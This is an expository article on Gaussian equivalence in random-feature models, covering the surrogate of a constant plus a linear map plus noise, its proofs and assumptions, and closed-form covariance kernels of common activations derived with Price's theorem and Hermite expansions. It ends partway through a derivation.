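# Gaussian equivalence for neural network features: replacing nonlinear random features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance

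## Random features and the Gaussian replacement

Gaussian equivalence is a result about high-dimensional two-layer neural networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so that training adjusts only the last layer. The hidden units' outputs do not follow a Gaussian distribution. If we replace them with Gaussian numbers that have the same means and covariances, and then retrain the last layer, the training error and the error on new data often come out nearly the same, with differences that shrink as the network and data set grow. The replacement turns a nonlinear problem into a linear one with Gaussian data, for which statisticians have exact answers.

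### The random feature model

The input is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, each an independent draw from the standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The first layer consists of $p$ weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_p$ of unit length, which form the rows of a matrix $W$. Hidden unit $j$ computes the weighted sum $w_j\cdot x$ and applies a fixed scalar function $\sigma$, the activation. Common choices are the ReLU, $\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)$, and the hyperbolic tangent. The outputs of all $p$ units make up the vector

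$$z=\sigma(Wx),\qquad z_j=\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

and its entries are the random features. The word "random" refers to $W$: whoever builds the model draws the rows once, without looking at any data, and never changes them. The prediction is the weighted sum $\theta\cdot z$, and the $p$ output weights in $\theta$ are all that training can alter.

Training needs $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. In most of the theory a hidden rule produces the labels, $y_i=f(u\cdot x_i)$ plus possible noise, where $u$ is a fixed direction that the learning algorithm does not know. If $f$ is the identity, the task is regression on a linear target. If $f$ is the sign function, the task is to sort inputs into two classes. Writing $z_i=\sigma(Wx_i)$ for the features of the $i$-th input, training picks the output weights

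$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(y_i,\theta\cdot z_i)+\lambda\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly a prediction fits its label. It may be the squared difference or, for two classes, the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y\,\theta\cdot z})$. The last term is the ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small.

The training error is the minimum value of this objective, including the penalty. The test error is the average of $(y-\hat\theta\cdot z)^2$ over a fresh input and its label. For two classes labeled $\pm 1$, we replace the prediction $\hat\theta\cdot z$ with its sign and divide the average by four, which gives the fraction of inputs that the model misclassifies.

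The model interests theorists partly because it is simple enough to solve and still behaves in some ways like a large network. The best-known example is double descent. As $p$ grows, the test error falls, climbs to a peak near the point where the model can just fit the training set, then falls again. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived this curve exactly for the squared loss with a ridge penalty. For the squared loss the peak is at $p=n$, where the number of unknowns equals the number of equations, but this count does not predict the peak for other losses. In a two-class example with logistic loss and three samples per input dimension, Dhifallah and Lu (2020), in *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features*, found the peak near $p=0.4\,n$.

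### Gaussian vectors, Gaussian processes and matched moments

A random vector is Gaussian if every weighted sum of its entries follows a Gaussian distribution. This condition is stronger than requiring each entry to be Gaussian on its own. The mean vector and covariance matrix of a Gaussian vector determine its whole distribution.

A Gaussian process is a collection of random variables, one for each value of some index, such that any finite selection forms a Gaussian vector. The index is often time or position, but for random features it is the weight vector. For a single random Gaussian input $x$, the weighted sums $w\cdot x$ over all unit vectors $w$ form a Gaussian process, because any finite set of them is linear in the same $x$ and therefore jointly Gaussian. Each sum has mean 0, and the covariance of $w\cdot x$ and $w'\cdot x$ is $w\cdot w'$. The $p$ hidden units apply the activation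 to the values of this process at $w_1,\dots,w_p$.

The activation destroys this property. The family $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ has the same index but is no longer Gaussian. A ReLU feature, for instance, equals exactly zero for half of all inputs and is never negative. It still has a mean and a covariance,

$$\mathbb E_x[z_j]=\mu_0,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}_x(z_j,z_k)=\kappa(w_j\cdot w_k)-\mu_0^2,$$

where the covariance kernel $\kappa(\rho)$ is the average product of two activations whose inputs are standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$. Exactly one Gaussian distribution shares these first and second moments, and a vector with that distribution is the Gaussian surrogate of $z$.

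The subscript $x$ means that these averages are taken over the input, with the weights held fixed. All $n$ training examples pass through the same $W$, so their feature vectors are independent given $W$, and the correlations are between entries of the same vector. An older and better-known Gaussian limit, that of infinitely wide networks, averages over random weights with the inputs fixed.

### The replacement

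In high dimension the surrogate takes a simple form. Let $G$ be a standard Gaussian variable and define three constants of the activation:

$$\mu_0=\mathbb E[\sigma(G)],\qquad \mu_1=\mathbb E[G\,\sigma(G)],\qquad \mu_*^2=\mathbb E[\sigma(G)^2]-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2 .$$

The first is the activation's mean and the second the size of its linear part. The residual strength $\mu_*$ measures everything else. The replacement is then

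$$\sigma(Wx)\;\longrightarrow\;\tilde z=\mu_0\mathbf 1+\mu_1Wx+\mu_*\,\xi,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of $p$ ones and $\xi$ is a vector of $p$ independent standard Gaussians, drawn afresh for each example and independent of $x$. A constant, a linear map of the input and pure noise stand in for the nonlinear layer.

For the ReLU, the constants are $\mu_0\approx0.40$, $\mu_1=0.5$ and $\mu_*\approx0.30$. The linear part therefore carries about 73 percent of each feature's variance, and noise replaces the nonlinear part, which carries the remaining 27 percent.

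Each $\tilde z_j$ has exactly the same mean and variance as $z_j$, and exactly the same covariance $\mu_1w_j$ with the input. The covariance with the input must match because the surrogate keeps the original inputs and labels, and the labels depend on $x$, so changing this covariance would change how the features relate to the labels. Only the covariance between two different features is approximate. The formula gives $\mu_1^2\,w_j\cdot w_k$, which differs from the true value by a term of order $(w_j\cdot w_k)^2$. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with $w_j\cdot w_k$ around $1/\sqrt d$, so the discrepancy is of order $1/d$. At $d=200$, a typical $w_j\cdot w_k$ is about 0.07 and its square about 0.005.

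Gaussian equivalence means that a specified quantity has the same limit under both sets of features. To compare test errors, one fits one set of output weights to the $z_i$ and another to the $\tilde z_i$, then tests each on new examples with the same type of features it was fitted to. The two test errors agree in the limit, although the weight vectors generally differ.

This is much weaker than saying that $z$ and $\tilde z$ have similar distributions, which they do not. You could tell a single vector of ReLU features from its surrogate, because only the surrogate has negative entries. The features are also a deterministic function of $d$ numbers, so when $p$ exceeds $d$ they lie on a curved $d$-dimensional surface in $p$-dimensional space, whereas the noise $\xi$ spreads the surrogate over all $p$ dimensions. The claim is that these differences do not noticeably affect training and test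 error. Physicists and probabilists use the term universality when the large-scale behaviour of a system depends on a few summary numbers and not on the detailed distribution of its parts.

The reason for wanting the replacement is practical. With the squared loss the fitted weights have a closed formula,

$$\hat\theta=\left(Z^\top Z/n+\lambda I\right)^{-1}Z^\top y/n,$$

where $Z$ is the matrix with rows $z_i$. Random matrix theory can then deal with the nonlinear features directly, as Mei and Montanari did. The logistic loss has no such formula, and neither does the max-margin classifier, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap. There the analysis relies on tools such as Gordon's comparison inequality, which replaces an optimisation problem over a large Gaussian matrix with a much simpler one and which requires Gaussian data. Correlation between the features would be no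 obstacle by itself, since a correlated Gaussian vector is a linear transformation of an independent one. The obstacle is that the features are correlated and non-Gaussian together. Once the surrogate removes the second difficulty, the machinery runs: Dhifallah and Lu reduced the training and test errors, for a broad family of convex losses, to a deterministic optimisation over four scalar variables.

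When the target is linear, the Gaussian replacement also makes the problem easier to understand. The label and the surrogate features are jointly Gaussian, so the problem becomes ordinary linear regression with noisy measurements of the input. *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) attributes part of the good behaviour of very wide models to this noise. The nonlinear part of the activation acts like noise in the features, and in the wide limit that noise has the effect of a ridge penalty, even when $\lambda$ is tiny.

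Simulations show the agreement at modest sizes. In *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, Hu and Lu (2020) tested regression with ReLU features and binary classification with tanh features and logistic loss. They fixed $d=200$ and $n=600$, varied $p$, and averaged over 100 trials. In both problems, the errors of the nonlinear model and its surrogate nearly coincided and followed the theoretical curve. Mei and Montanari simulated only the surrogate, with $d=100$ and $n=300$, and it matched the formula they had proved for the nonlinear features.

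### How the equivalence got its name

Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht introduced random features in 2007 to speed up kernel methods, which compare every pair of training examples and so require too much computation on large data sets. The average product of a few thousand random features approximates the kernel, so a linear model fitted to those features can replace the kernel method. In the 2010s, work on random matrices showed that the activation affects the spectrum of large feature matrices only through the constants $\mu_0$, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_*$. Research moved from spectra to learning in 2019, when Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, studied least squares on the output of a random one-layer network. Mei and Montanari then wrote down the surrogate model and showed that its test error under ridge regression has the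 same limit as that of the nonlinear features. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, used the term "Gaussian Equivalence Property", and Montanari, Ruan and colleagues conjectured that the surrogate also gives the right error for max-margin classification. Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, extended the predictions to general convex losses with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, proved a "Gaussian Equivalence Theorem" for a projection $\theta\cdot z$ whose weights $\theta$ are fixed in advance. Trained weights depend on the features they multiply, so Dhifallah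 and Lu needed the property to hold for all $\theta$ at once, and they named this stronger statement the uniform Gaussian equivalence conjecture. In 2020, Hu and Lu proved for a class of models that the nonlinear features and the Gaussian surrogate have the same limiting training error and, under one further assumption, the same limiting test error.

### Three premises

Some of Hu and Lu's assumptions are there for convenience in the proof. Hu and Lu require an odd activation, $\sigma(-t)=-\sigma(t)$, which admits tanh and excludes the ReLU, although their ReLU simulation agrees with the surrogate. They consider this restriction a limitation of their method and expect the equivalence to hold more widely. They also require a smooth loss and a strongly convex penalty. Three other assumptions matter more because they justify the replacement.

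Under proportional scaling, $n$, $p$ and $d$ go to infinity together while $n/d$ and $p/d$ approach fixed numbers. This keeps the number of feature pairs small enough, relative to $d$, that the tiny mismatches between covariances are harmless in the cases the proof covers. It also limits what the model can learn. Mei and Montanari, citing earlier work, note that random features can fit only linear functions as long as $p$ grows more slowly than $d^2$ by some power of $d$. Any nonlinear part of the target therefore stays in the test error however large $p/d$ becomes. When $n$ and $p$ are of order $d^2$, the model can learn from the quadratic part of the activation, so a surrogate that treats that part as noise is no longer reliable.

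The inputs must be Gaussian with independent coordinates, so that each $w_j\cdot x$ is a standard Gaussian variable and three averages over $G$ can describe the activation. Small departures from this condition do not invalidate the result. Mei and Montanari proved their formula for inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, whose projections onto any fixed direction are almost Gaussian in high dimension. The coordinates of photographs and text, however, depend on one another in ways that a covariance matrix does not capture, and a weighted sum of them need not be close to Gaussian.

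Finally, the first-layer weights $W$ must be independent of the training data. Whether they are random matters less. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues allowed a deterministic $W$, provided that its entries satisfy certain balance conditions, which rule out strong alignment between the first-layer weights and the weights that act on the features. The argument is harder to extend to a $W$ that already depends on the examples used to train $\theta$. Ordinary neural network training produces such a matrix, because each gradient step on the first layer moves its rows in directions computed from the data.

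## Covariance kernels of common activations

The covariance of two random features, $\kappa(w_j\cdot w_k)-\mu_0^2$, depends on the activation only through the one-variable function $\kappa$. For most activations in use, $\kappa$ has a closed form, so a layer's exact covariance matrix can be computed from its weights without sampling. Researchers derived some of these formulas before random features were introduced, to describe networks with infinitely many hidden units or to follow the training of very small networks.

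### Two weighted sums and one correlation

Take two hidden units with unit-length weight vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$. The average product of their features is an integral over all $d$ coordinates of $x$, but the features depend on $x$ only through the two numbers $u=w_i\cdot x$ and $v=w_j\cdot x$. These are two values of the Gaussian process described earlier, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is $\rho=w_i\cdot w_j$. A two-dimensional Gaussian with these means and variances has no other free parameter, so the average product depends on $\rho$ alone:

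$$\kappa(\rho)=\mathbb E[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)]=\iint \sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)\,p_\rho(u,v)\,du\,dv,$$

$$p_\rho(u,v)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2-2\rho uv+v^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}\right).$$

Since the weight vectors have unit length, $\rho$ is also the cosine of the angle between them.

The kernel $\kappa(\rho)$ can be computed without a double integral at three values of $\rho$. At $\rho=0$, $u$ and $v$ are independent, so $\kappa(0)=\mu_0^2$. At $\rho=1$ they are equal, so $\kappa(1)=\mathbb E[\sigma(G)^2]$. At $\rho=-1$ we have $v=-u$, so $\kappa(-1)=\mathbb E[\sigma(G)\sigma(-G)]$, which is zero for the ReLU because $u$ and $-u$ are never both positive.

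### Price's theorem

The cross term $uv$ in the exponent makes a direct attack on the integral awkward. It is easier to work out how $\kappa$ changes with $\rho$. Price's theorem gives the rate of change:

$$\kappa'(\rho)=\mathbb E[\sigma'(u)\,\sigma'(v)].$$

In other words, the slope of an activation's kernel is the kernel of the activation's derivative.

Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, prove this in a few lines by writing the density as a Fourier integral,

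$$p_\rho(u,v)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^2}\iint e^{-i(au+bv)}\,e^{-\frac12(a^2+2\rho ab+b^2)}\,da\,db .$$

Differentiating in $\rho$ gives a factor of $-ab$. Differentiating once in $u$ and once in $v$ gives $(-ia)(-ib)$, which is also $-ab$, so $\partial p_\rho/\partial\rho=\partial^2p_\rho/\partial u\,\partial v$. We insert this into the integral for $\kappa'$ and integrate by parts once in each variable. The two minus signs cancel, the derivatives move from the density to the activations, and the boundary terms vanish because the Gaussian density decays much faster than any common activation grows.

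The ReLU has a kink and the sign function has a jump, so their derivatives are not all ordinary functions. Price's theorem still holds if $\sigma'$ or $\sigma''$ contains a Dirac delta. Price published the result in 1958 for products of one-variable functions, and McMahon extended it in 1964 to general functions of two variables. *A general version of Price's theorem* (Voigtlaender, 2017) covers any number of variables and allows tempered distributions, which include the delta.

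### The ReLU and the sign function

The derivative of the ReLU is the step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the step function is a delta at zero. Applying Price's theorem twice therefore removes the integral altogether and leaves the value of the density at the origin:

$$\kappa''(\rho)=\mathbb E[\delta(u)\delta(v)]=p_\rho(0,0)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} .$$

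Now integrate back from $\rho=0$. At that point the two units are independent and each is active half of the time, so $\kappa'(0)=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$, and

$$\kappa'(\rho)=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}=\frac{\pi-\arccos\rho}{2\pi}.$$

For the second integration the starting value is $\kappa(0)=\mu_0^2=1/(2\pi)$, and the integral of $\arcsin$ from 0 to $\rho$ is $\rho\arcsin\rho+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-1$. Collecting terms gives

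$$\kappa(\rho)=\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)}{2\pi}.$$

The kernel is $1/(2\pi)\approx0.159$ at $\rho=0$. At $\rho=0.5$ the angle is $\pi/3$ and the numerator is $0.866+0.5\times2.094=1.913$, so $\kappa(0.5)\approx0.304$. At $\rho=1$ the kernel is exactly 0.5, as it should be, because a ReLU keeps half of the mean square of a standard Gaussian.

The intermediate formula for $\kappa'$ is the kernel of the step function. *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks* (2020) lists the kernels of the activation and its derivative side by side because the theory of trained wide networks uses both.

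The sign function takes only one step. Its derivative is $2\delta$, so $\kappa'(\rho)=4\,p_\rho(0,0)=\frac{2}{\pi}(1-\rho^2)^{-1/2}$. The sign function has mean zero, which fixes $\kappa(0)=0$, and the result is the arcsine kernel

$$\kappa(\rho)=\frac2\pi\arcsin\rho .$$

There is also a geometric route to these formulas. Only the component of $x$ in the plane of $w_i$ and $w_j$ matters, and it has a uniformly random direction in that plane. Let $\varphi=\arccos\rho$ be the angle between the weight vectors. Both units are active when the direction of $x$ lies within 90 degrees of each vector, and those directions fill a sector of angle $\pi-\varphi$ out of the full $2\pi$. That fraction is the step kernel. For the ReLU, write the component as a length $r$ and a direction $\psi$, so that $u=r\cos\psi$ and $v=r\cos(\psi-\varphi)$. The length is independent of the direction and has $\mathbb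 E[r^2]=2$, so

$$\kappa(\rho)=\frac{2}{2\pi}\int_{\varphi-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\psi\,\cos(\psi-\varphi)\,d\psi=\frac{\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi}{2\pi},$$

the same formula in terms of the angle.

### Powers of the ReLU

Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, used polar coordinates to handle a whole family at once: the activations $\sigma_n(t)$ equal to $t^n$ for positive $t$ and 0 otherwise. The case $n=0$ is the step, $n=1$ the ReLU and $n=2$ a one-sided parabola. Their result in the notation used here is $\kappa_n(\rho)=J_n(\varphi)/(2\pi)$, with

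$$J_n(\varphi)=(-1)^n(\sin\varphi)^{2n+1}\left(\frac{1}{\sin\varphi}\frac{\partial}{\partial\varphi}\right)^{\!n}\frac{\pi-\varphi}{\sin\varphi}.$$

The first three cases are $J_0=\pi-\varphi$, $J_1=\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi$ and $J_2=3\sin\varphi\cos\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)(1+2\cos^2\varphi)$. Price's theorem links neighbouring members of the family, since $\sigma_n'=n\,\sigma_{n-1}$ for $n\ge1$ and therefore $\kappa_n'=n^2\kappa_{n-1}$.

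Cho and Saul define $k_n=2\kappa_n$, so that their kernels for $n=0$ and $n=1$ equal 1 at $\rho=1$. Anyone copying a formula from this literature has to check which convention it follows. For instance, *Neighborhood Sampling Does Not Learn the Same Graph Neural Network* (2025) writes the ReLU kernel as half of $k_1$. The name "arc-cosine kernel" comes from the case $n=0$, where $k_0=1-\frac1\pi\arccos\rho$.

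In their 2009 work, Cho and Saul held the inputs fixed and averaged over random Gaussian weights, which produces the same double integral. Their purpose differed from that of Gaussian equivalence: they used the result to compare pairs of training examples in a support vector machine, a classifier that needs only such pairwise values. One task was to decide whether a rectangle in a 28×28 image is wider than it is tall. Error rates ranged from 22.36 to 25.64 percent across different powers and numbers of layers. The best earlier results were 24.04 percent for the usual Gaussian kernel and 22.50 percent for a deep belief net, an early kind of deep network.

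### The error function

The error function, $\operatorname{erf}(t)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^t e^{-s^2}ds$, is a smooth S-shaped curve that closely resembles tanh after rescaling. Theorists often prefer it to tanh because its kernel has a closed form. With the convenient scaling $\sigma(t)=\operatorname{erf}(t/\sqrt2)$ the derivative is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,e^{-t^2/2}$, and Price's theorem leaves a purely Gaussian integral:

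$$\kappa'(\rho)=\frac2\pi\,\mathbb E\!\left[e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2}\right]=\frac2\pi\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{4-\rho^2}},\qquad \kappa(\rho)=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac\rho2 .$$

The formula is easy to check at $\rho=1$. Since $\operatorname{erf}(t/\sqrt2)=2\Phi(t)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, the feature is uniform on $[-1,1]$. Its variance is $1/3$, which matches the formula's value, $\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac12=\frac13$.

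The kernel is usually credited to *Computing with infinite networks* (Williams, 1997), which needed the covariance function of an infinitely wide network with random weights. Williams put a dummy scale parameter inside one of the two error functions, differentiated with respect to it, integrated by parts, and recognised the derivative of an arcsine. Williams thanks David Saad and David Barber for help with this result. Saad and Sara Solla had already used the same integrals for fixed weights and random inputs, which is the case that matters here.

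Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied a small student network that learns from the outputs of a fixed teacher network. Each network's output is the sum of its hidden units, which use the activation $\operatorname{erf}(t/\sqrt2)$. The squared difference between the two outputs expands into products of pairs of activations. Averaging each product over the inputs gives an arcsine of the overlaps between weight vectors, so the student's average error is an explicit sum of arcsines. With three hidden units in each network, the formula gives an error of 0.0203 on the plateau where training with a small learning rate stalls before the student's units specialise.

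### A table of kernels

*A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks* (Louart, Liao and Couillet, 2017) tabulates the kernels of the step, sign, ReLU, absolute value, error function, cosine and sine for vectors of any length. The table below gives these kernels for unit vectors, along with Cho and Saul's kernel for the squared ReLU and two other cases. The numerical columns are useful for checking code.

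| Activation $\sigma(t)$ | Kernel $\kappa(\rho)$ | $\kappa(0)$ | $\kappa(0.5)$ | $\kappa(1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, $1$ if $t>0$, else $0$ | $(\pi-\arccos\rho)/(2\pi)$ | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Sign | $\frac2\pi\arcsin\rho$ | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| ReLU, $\max(t,0)$ | $[\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho(\pi-\arccos\rho)]/(2\pi)$ | 0.159 | 0.304 | 0.500 |
| Squared ReLU, $\max(t,0)^2$ | $[3\rho\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+(1+2\rho^2)(\pi-\arccos\rho)]/(2\pi)$ | 0.250 | 0.707 | 1.500 |
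| Absolute value | $\frac2\pi[\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\arcsin\rho]$ | 0.637 | 0.718 | 1 |
| $\operatorname{erf}(t/\sqrt2)$ | $\frac2\pi\arcsin(\rho/2)$ | 0 | 0.161 | 0.333 |
| GELU, $t\,\Phi(t)$ | $\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{1}{2\pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{4-\rho^2}}+\rho\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}\right]$ | 0.080 | 0.227 | 0.425 |
| Cosine | $e^{-1}\cosh\rho$ | 0.368 | 0.415 | 0.568 |
| Sine | $e^{-1}\sinh\rho$ | 0 | 0.192 | 0.432 |
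| Second Hermite polynomial, $(t^2-1)/\sqrt2$ | $\rho^2$ | 0 | 0.250 | 1 |

The GELU is a smoothed ReLU that many language models use. *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (Tsuchida, Pearce et al., 2020) derives its kernel following Williams's approach, using two dummy parameters and a partial differential equation, and checks the result against simulated networks with 3,000 units per layer. The formula covers inputs of any size, and at unit variance most of its terms cancel, leaving the short expression in the table. The paper also derives the kernel of the ELU, another smooth variant of the ReLU, but that expression is long, involves univariate and bivariate Gaussian distribution functions, and can cause numerical instability.

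The cosine kernel follows from the identity $\cos u\cos v=\frac12[\cos(u+v)+\cos(u-v)]$ and the fact that the average of $\cos$ over a centered Gaussian of variance $s^2$ is $e^{-s^2/2}$. The variances of $u+v$ and $u-v$ are $2+2\rho$ and $2-2\rho$, so the kernel is $e^{-1}\cosh\rho$. The sine kernel follows in the same way. The two kernels sum to $e^{\rho-1}=e^{-\|w_i-w_j\|^2/2}$, the Gaussian kernel that Rahimi and Recht approximated with random features.

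Louart and colleagues also point out that the ReLU is $\frac12t+\frac12|t|$. One part is odd and the other even, so the cross terms average to zero and the kernels simply add, each with weight $\frac14$. A similar split handles the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope $\alpha$ rather than setting them to zero. Liao and Couillet (2018), in *On the Spectrum of Random Features Maps of High Dimensional Data*, include this activation in their own table. At unit variance its kernel is

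$$\kappa(\rho)=\frac{1+\alpha^2}{2}\,\rho+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2\pi}\left[\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\rho\arccos\rho\right].$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the identity's kernel $\rho$, $\alpha=0$ gives the ReLU, and $\alpha=-1$ gives the absolute value.

None of these tables include the hyperbolic tangent. One either evaluates the double integral numerically, which is fast in two dimensions, or replaces tanh with a rescaled error function.

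The Hermite entry shows how much the whole table owes to Gaussian inputs. For quadratic activations Louart and colleagues worked out the average for a random vector with independent coordinates of any distribution. If the coordinates of $x$ have variance 1 and fourth moment $m_4$, the kernel of the second Hermite polynomial becomes

$$\rho^2+\frac{m_4-3}{2}\sum_{k=1}^d w_{ik}^2\,w_{jk}^2 .$$

For Gaussian inputs, $m_4=3$ and the second term is zero. For random-sign inputs, $m_4=1$, and the second term is $-1/d$ when the weights are evenly spread. The typical size of $\rho^2$ is also $1/d$, so the correction is as large as the kernel itself, and the average depends on the weights through more than just $\rho$.

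### Subtracting the mean

Since $\kappa(0)=\mu_0^2$, the covariance matrix of the whole feature vector is

$$\kappa(WW^\top)-\kappa(0)\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where $\kappa$ acts on each entry separately. This is exact for Gaussian inputs. For inputs on a sphere and activations such as the ReLU or the absolute value, *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (2021) gives the same expression, after rescaling, up to an error matrix whose largest eigenvalue is of order $1/d$.

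Subtracting the squared mean changes nothing for an odd activation such as tanh, erf or sign, but it matters a great deal for the ReLU. Two ReLU units with perpendicular weights have an average product of 0.159, although their features are independent. At $\rho=0.5$ the ratio $\kappa(\rho)/\kappa(1)$ is 0.61, whereas the correlation between the features is $(0.304-0.159)/(0.5-0.159)\approx0.43$. At $\rho=-1$ the average product is zero and the correlation is about $-0.47$.

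The effect on eigenvalues is larger still, because the constant 0.159 appears in every entry of $\kappa(WW^\top)$. With $p=1000$ features it contributes an eigenvalue of about 159 along the direction $\mathbf 1$, while at $d=200$ all the other eigenvalues are below about 3. The nonzero mean also lets the model fit an intercept with almost no penalty. Giving every output weight the value $c/(p\mu_0)$ adds roughly $c$ to every prediction, and the ridge penalty on these weights is only $\lambda c^2/(p\mu_0^2)$. Odd activations don't provide this intercept, and centring the features removes it, so a model trained on centred features needs an explicit intercept to replace it.

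### Inputs with a different variance

If the weight vectors do not have unit length, or the input coordinates do not have unit variance, then $w_i\cdot x$ has some standard deviation $s_i$ and the kernel becomes $\mathbb E[\sigma(s_iu)\,\sigma(s_jv)]$, where $u$ and $v$ still have correlation $\rho$.

For Cho and Saul's family the scale comes out as a factor, $(s_is_j)^n\kappa_n(\rho)$. The step and the sign ignore it completely, and the ReLU kernel is multiplied by $s_is_j$. Other activations change shape. For $\operatorname{erf}(t/\sqrt2)$ the formula in Saad and Solla's work amounts to

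$$\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{s_is_j\,\rho}{\sqrt{(1+s_i^2)(1+s_j^2)}} .$$

With both standard deviations equal to 1 the argument is $\rho/2$, and with both equal to 3 it is $0.9\rho$. As the standard deviations grow further, the kernel approaches that of the sign function, because most inputs land on the flat parts of the curve. When the standard deviations are small, the activation is nearly linear, and so is the kernel. The cosine kernel at standard deviation 3 is $e^{-9}\cosh(9\rho)$, which is 0.5 at $\rho=1$ but only 0.006 at $\rho=0.5$, so even fairly similar weight vectors produce almost uncorrelated features.

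The GELU lies between these cases. Tsuchida and colleagues asked what standard deviation the first-layer weights need for a unit's average squared output to equal the squared length of the input. The ReLU needs $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ for every input. The GELU needs 1.59 for inputs of length 0.5, 1.47 for length 1 and 1.42 for length 5. It approaches the ReLU value because its rounded corner becomes negligible at large scales. The constants $\mu_0$, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_*$ of a GELU, a tanh or an erf therefore depend on the input scale and have to be recomputed when it changes.

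### Smoothness at ρ = 1

The behaviour of $\kappa$ near $\rho=1$ describes pairs of units with almost the same weights. Their features differ by a mean square of

$$\mathbb E[(z_i-z_j)^2]=2\,[\kappa(1)-\kappa(\rho)].$$

Two step units disagree only when the input falls between their boundaries, which happens with probability $\varphi/\pi$. The mean squared difference between two ReLU units is about $\varphi^2/2$. Reducing the angle $\varphi$ from 0.1 to 0.01 radians divides the step units' probability of disagreement by ten, from 0.032 to 0.0032, and the ReLU units' mean squared difference by about a hundred, from 0.0049 to 0.00005.

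Price's theorem turns this into a general rule. Applying it $k$ times and setting $\rho=1$ gives

$$\kappa^{(k)}(1)=\mathbb E\!\left[\sigma^{(k)}(G)^2\right],$$

so the kernel has a finite $k$-th derivative at $\rho=1$ only if the $k$-th derivative of the activation has a finite mean square. A jump in the activation makes $\sigma'$ a delta, whose square has no finite average, and the kernels of the step and sign functions accordingly reach $\rho=1$ with a vertical tangent. A kink postpones the trouble by one derivative. The ReLU kernel arrives with slope $\frac12$, but its second derivative grows without bound. The kernels of erf and the GELU remain smooth until $\rho=2$, well outside the range of a correlation, and a polynomial activation has a polynomial kernel.

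*Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* later examined the surfaces that Cho and Saul's kernels induce in feature space. It found that the simplest of these kernels, the one for the step function, does not define a Riemannian geometry, because a Riemannian metric requires squared distances to shrink like $\varphi^2$ as the angle $\varphi$ goes to zero, and for the step function they shrink only like $\varphi$.

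In a layer of random weights, nearly parallel pairs of weight vectors are very rare. At $d=200$, an overlap of 0.3 is more than four standard deviations from zero. The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix therefore depend almost entirely on $\kappa$ near $\rho=0$, where the low-order terms of its power series dominate, while the diagonal entries are given by $\kappa(1)$.

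## Why the features look like a linear map plus noise

The coefficients in a covariance kernel's power series measure how much of the activation is constant, linear, quadratic and so on. When the weight vectors are random, the constant and linear parts produce feature correlations that persist in high dimension. The higher-order parts of different features are almost uncorrelated, so independent noise of the same variance can replace them.

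### Hermite polynomials and the power series of κ

The Hermite polynomials are the natural polynomials for a Gaussian variable. The first four, scaled to have mean square 1, are

$$h_0(t)=1,\qquad h_1(t)=t,\qquad h_2(t)=\frac{t^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_3(t)=\frac{t^3-3t}{\sqrt6}.$$

If $G$ is a standard Gaussian, then $\mathbb E[h_k(G)h_l(G)]$ is 1 when $k=l$ and 0 otherwise. Any activation with a finite mean square has an expansion

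$$\sigma(t)=\sum_{k=0}^\infty\mu_k\,h_k(t),\qquad \mu_k=\mathbb E[\sigma(G)h_k(G)],$$

and the coefficients $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the mean and linear part defined earlier. The cross terms average to zero, so $\mathbb E[\sigma(G)^2]=\sum_k\mu_k^2$, and the squared residual strength $\mu_*^2$ is the sum of $\mu_k^2$ over $k\ge2$.

To get the kernel we need the average of $h_k(u)h_l(v)$ for two standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$. All the polynomials come from one generating function,

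$$e^{st-s^2/2}=\sum_{k=0}^\infty\frac{s^k}{\sqrt{k!}}\,h_k(t).$$

Take this function at $t=u$ with parameter $s$, multiply it by the same function at $t=v$ with parameter $r$, and average. The exponent $su+rv$ is Gaussian with variance $s^2+r^2+2sr\rho$, so the average is $e^{sr\rho}$, whose series is $\sum_k (sr\rho)^k/k!$. Matching powers of $s$ and $r$ on the two sides gives

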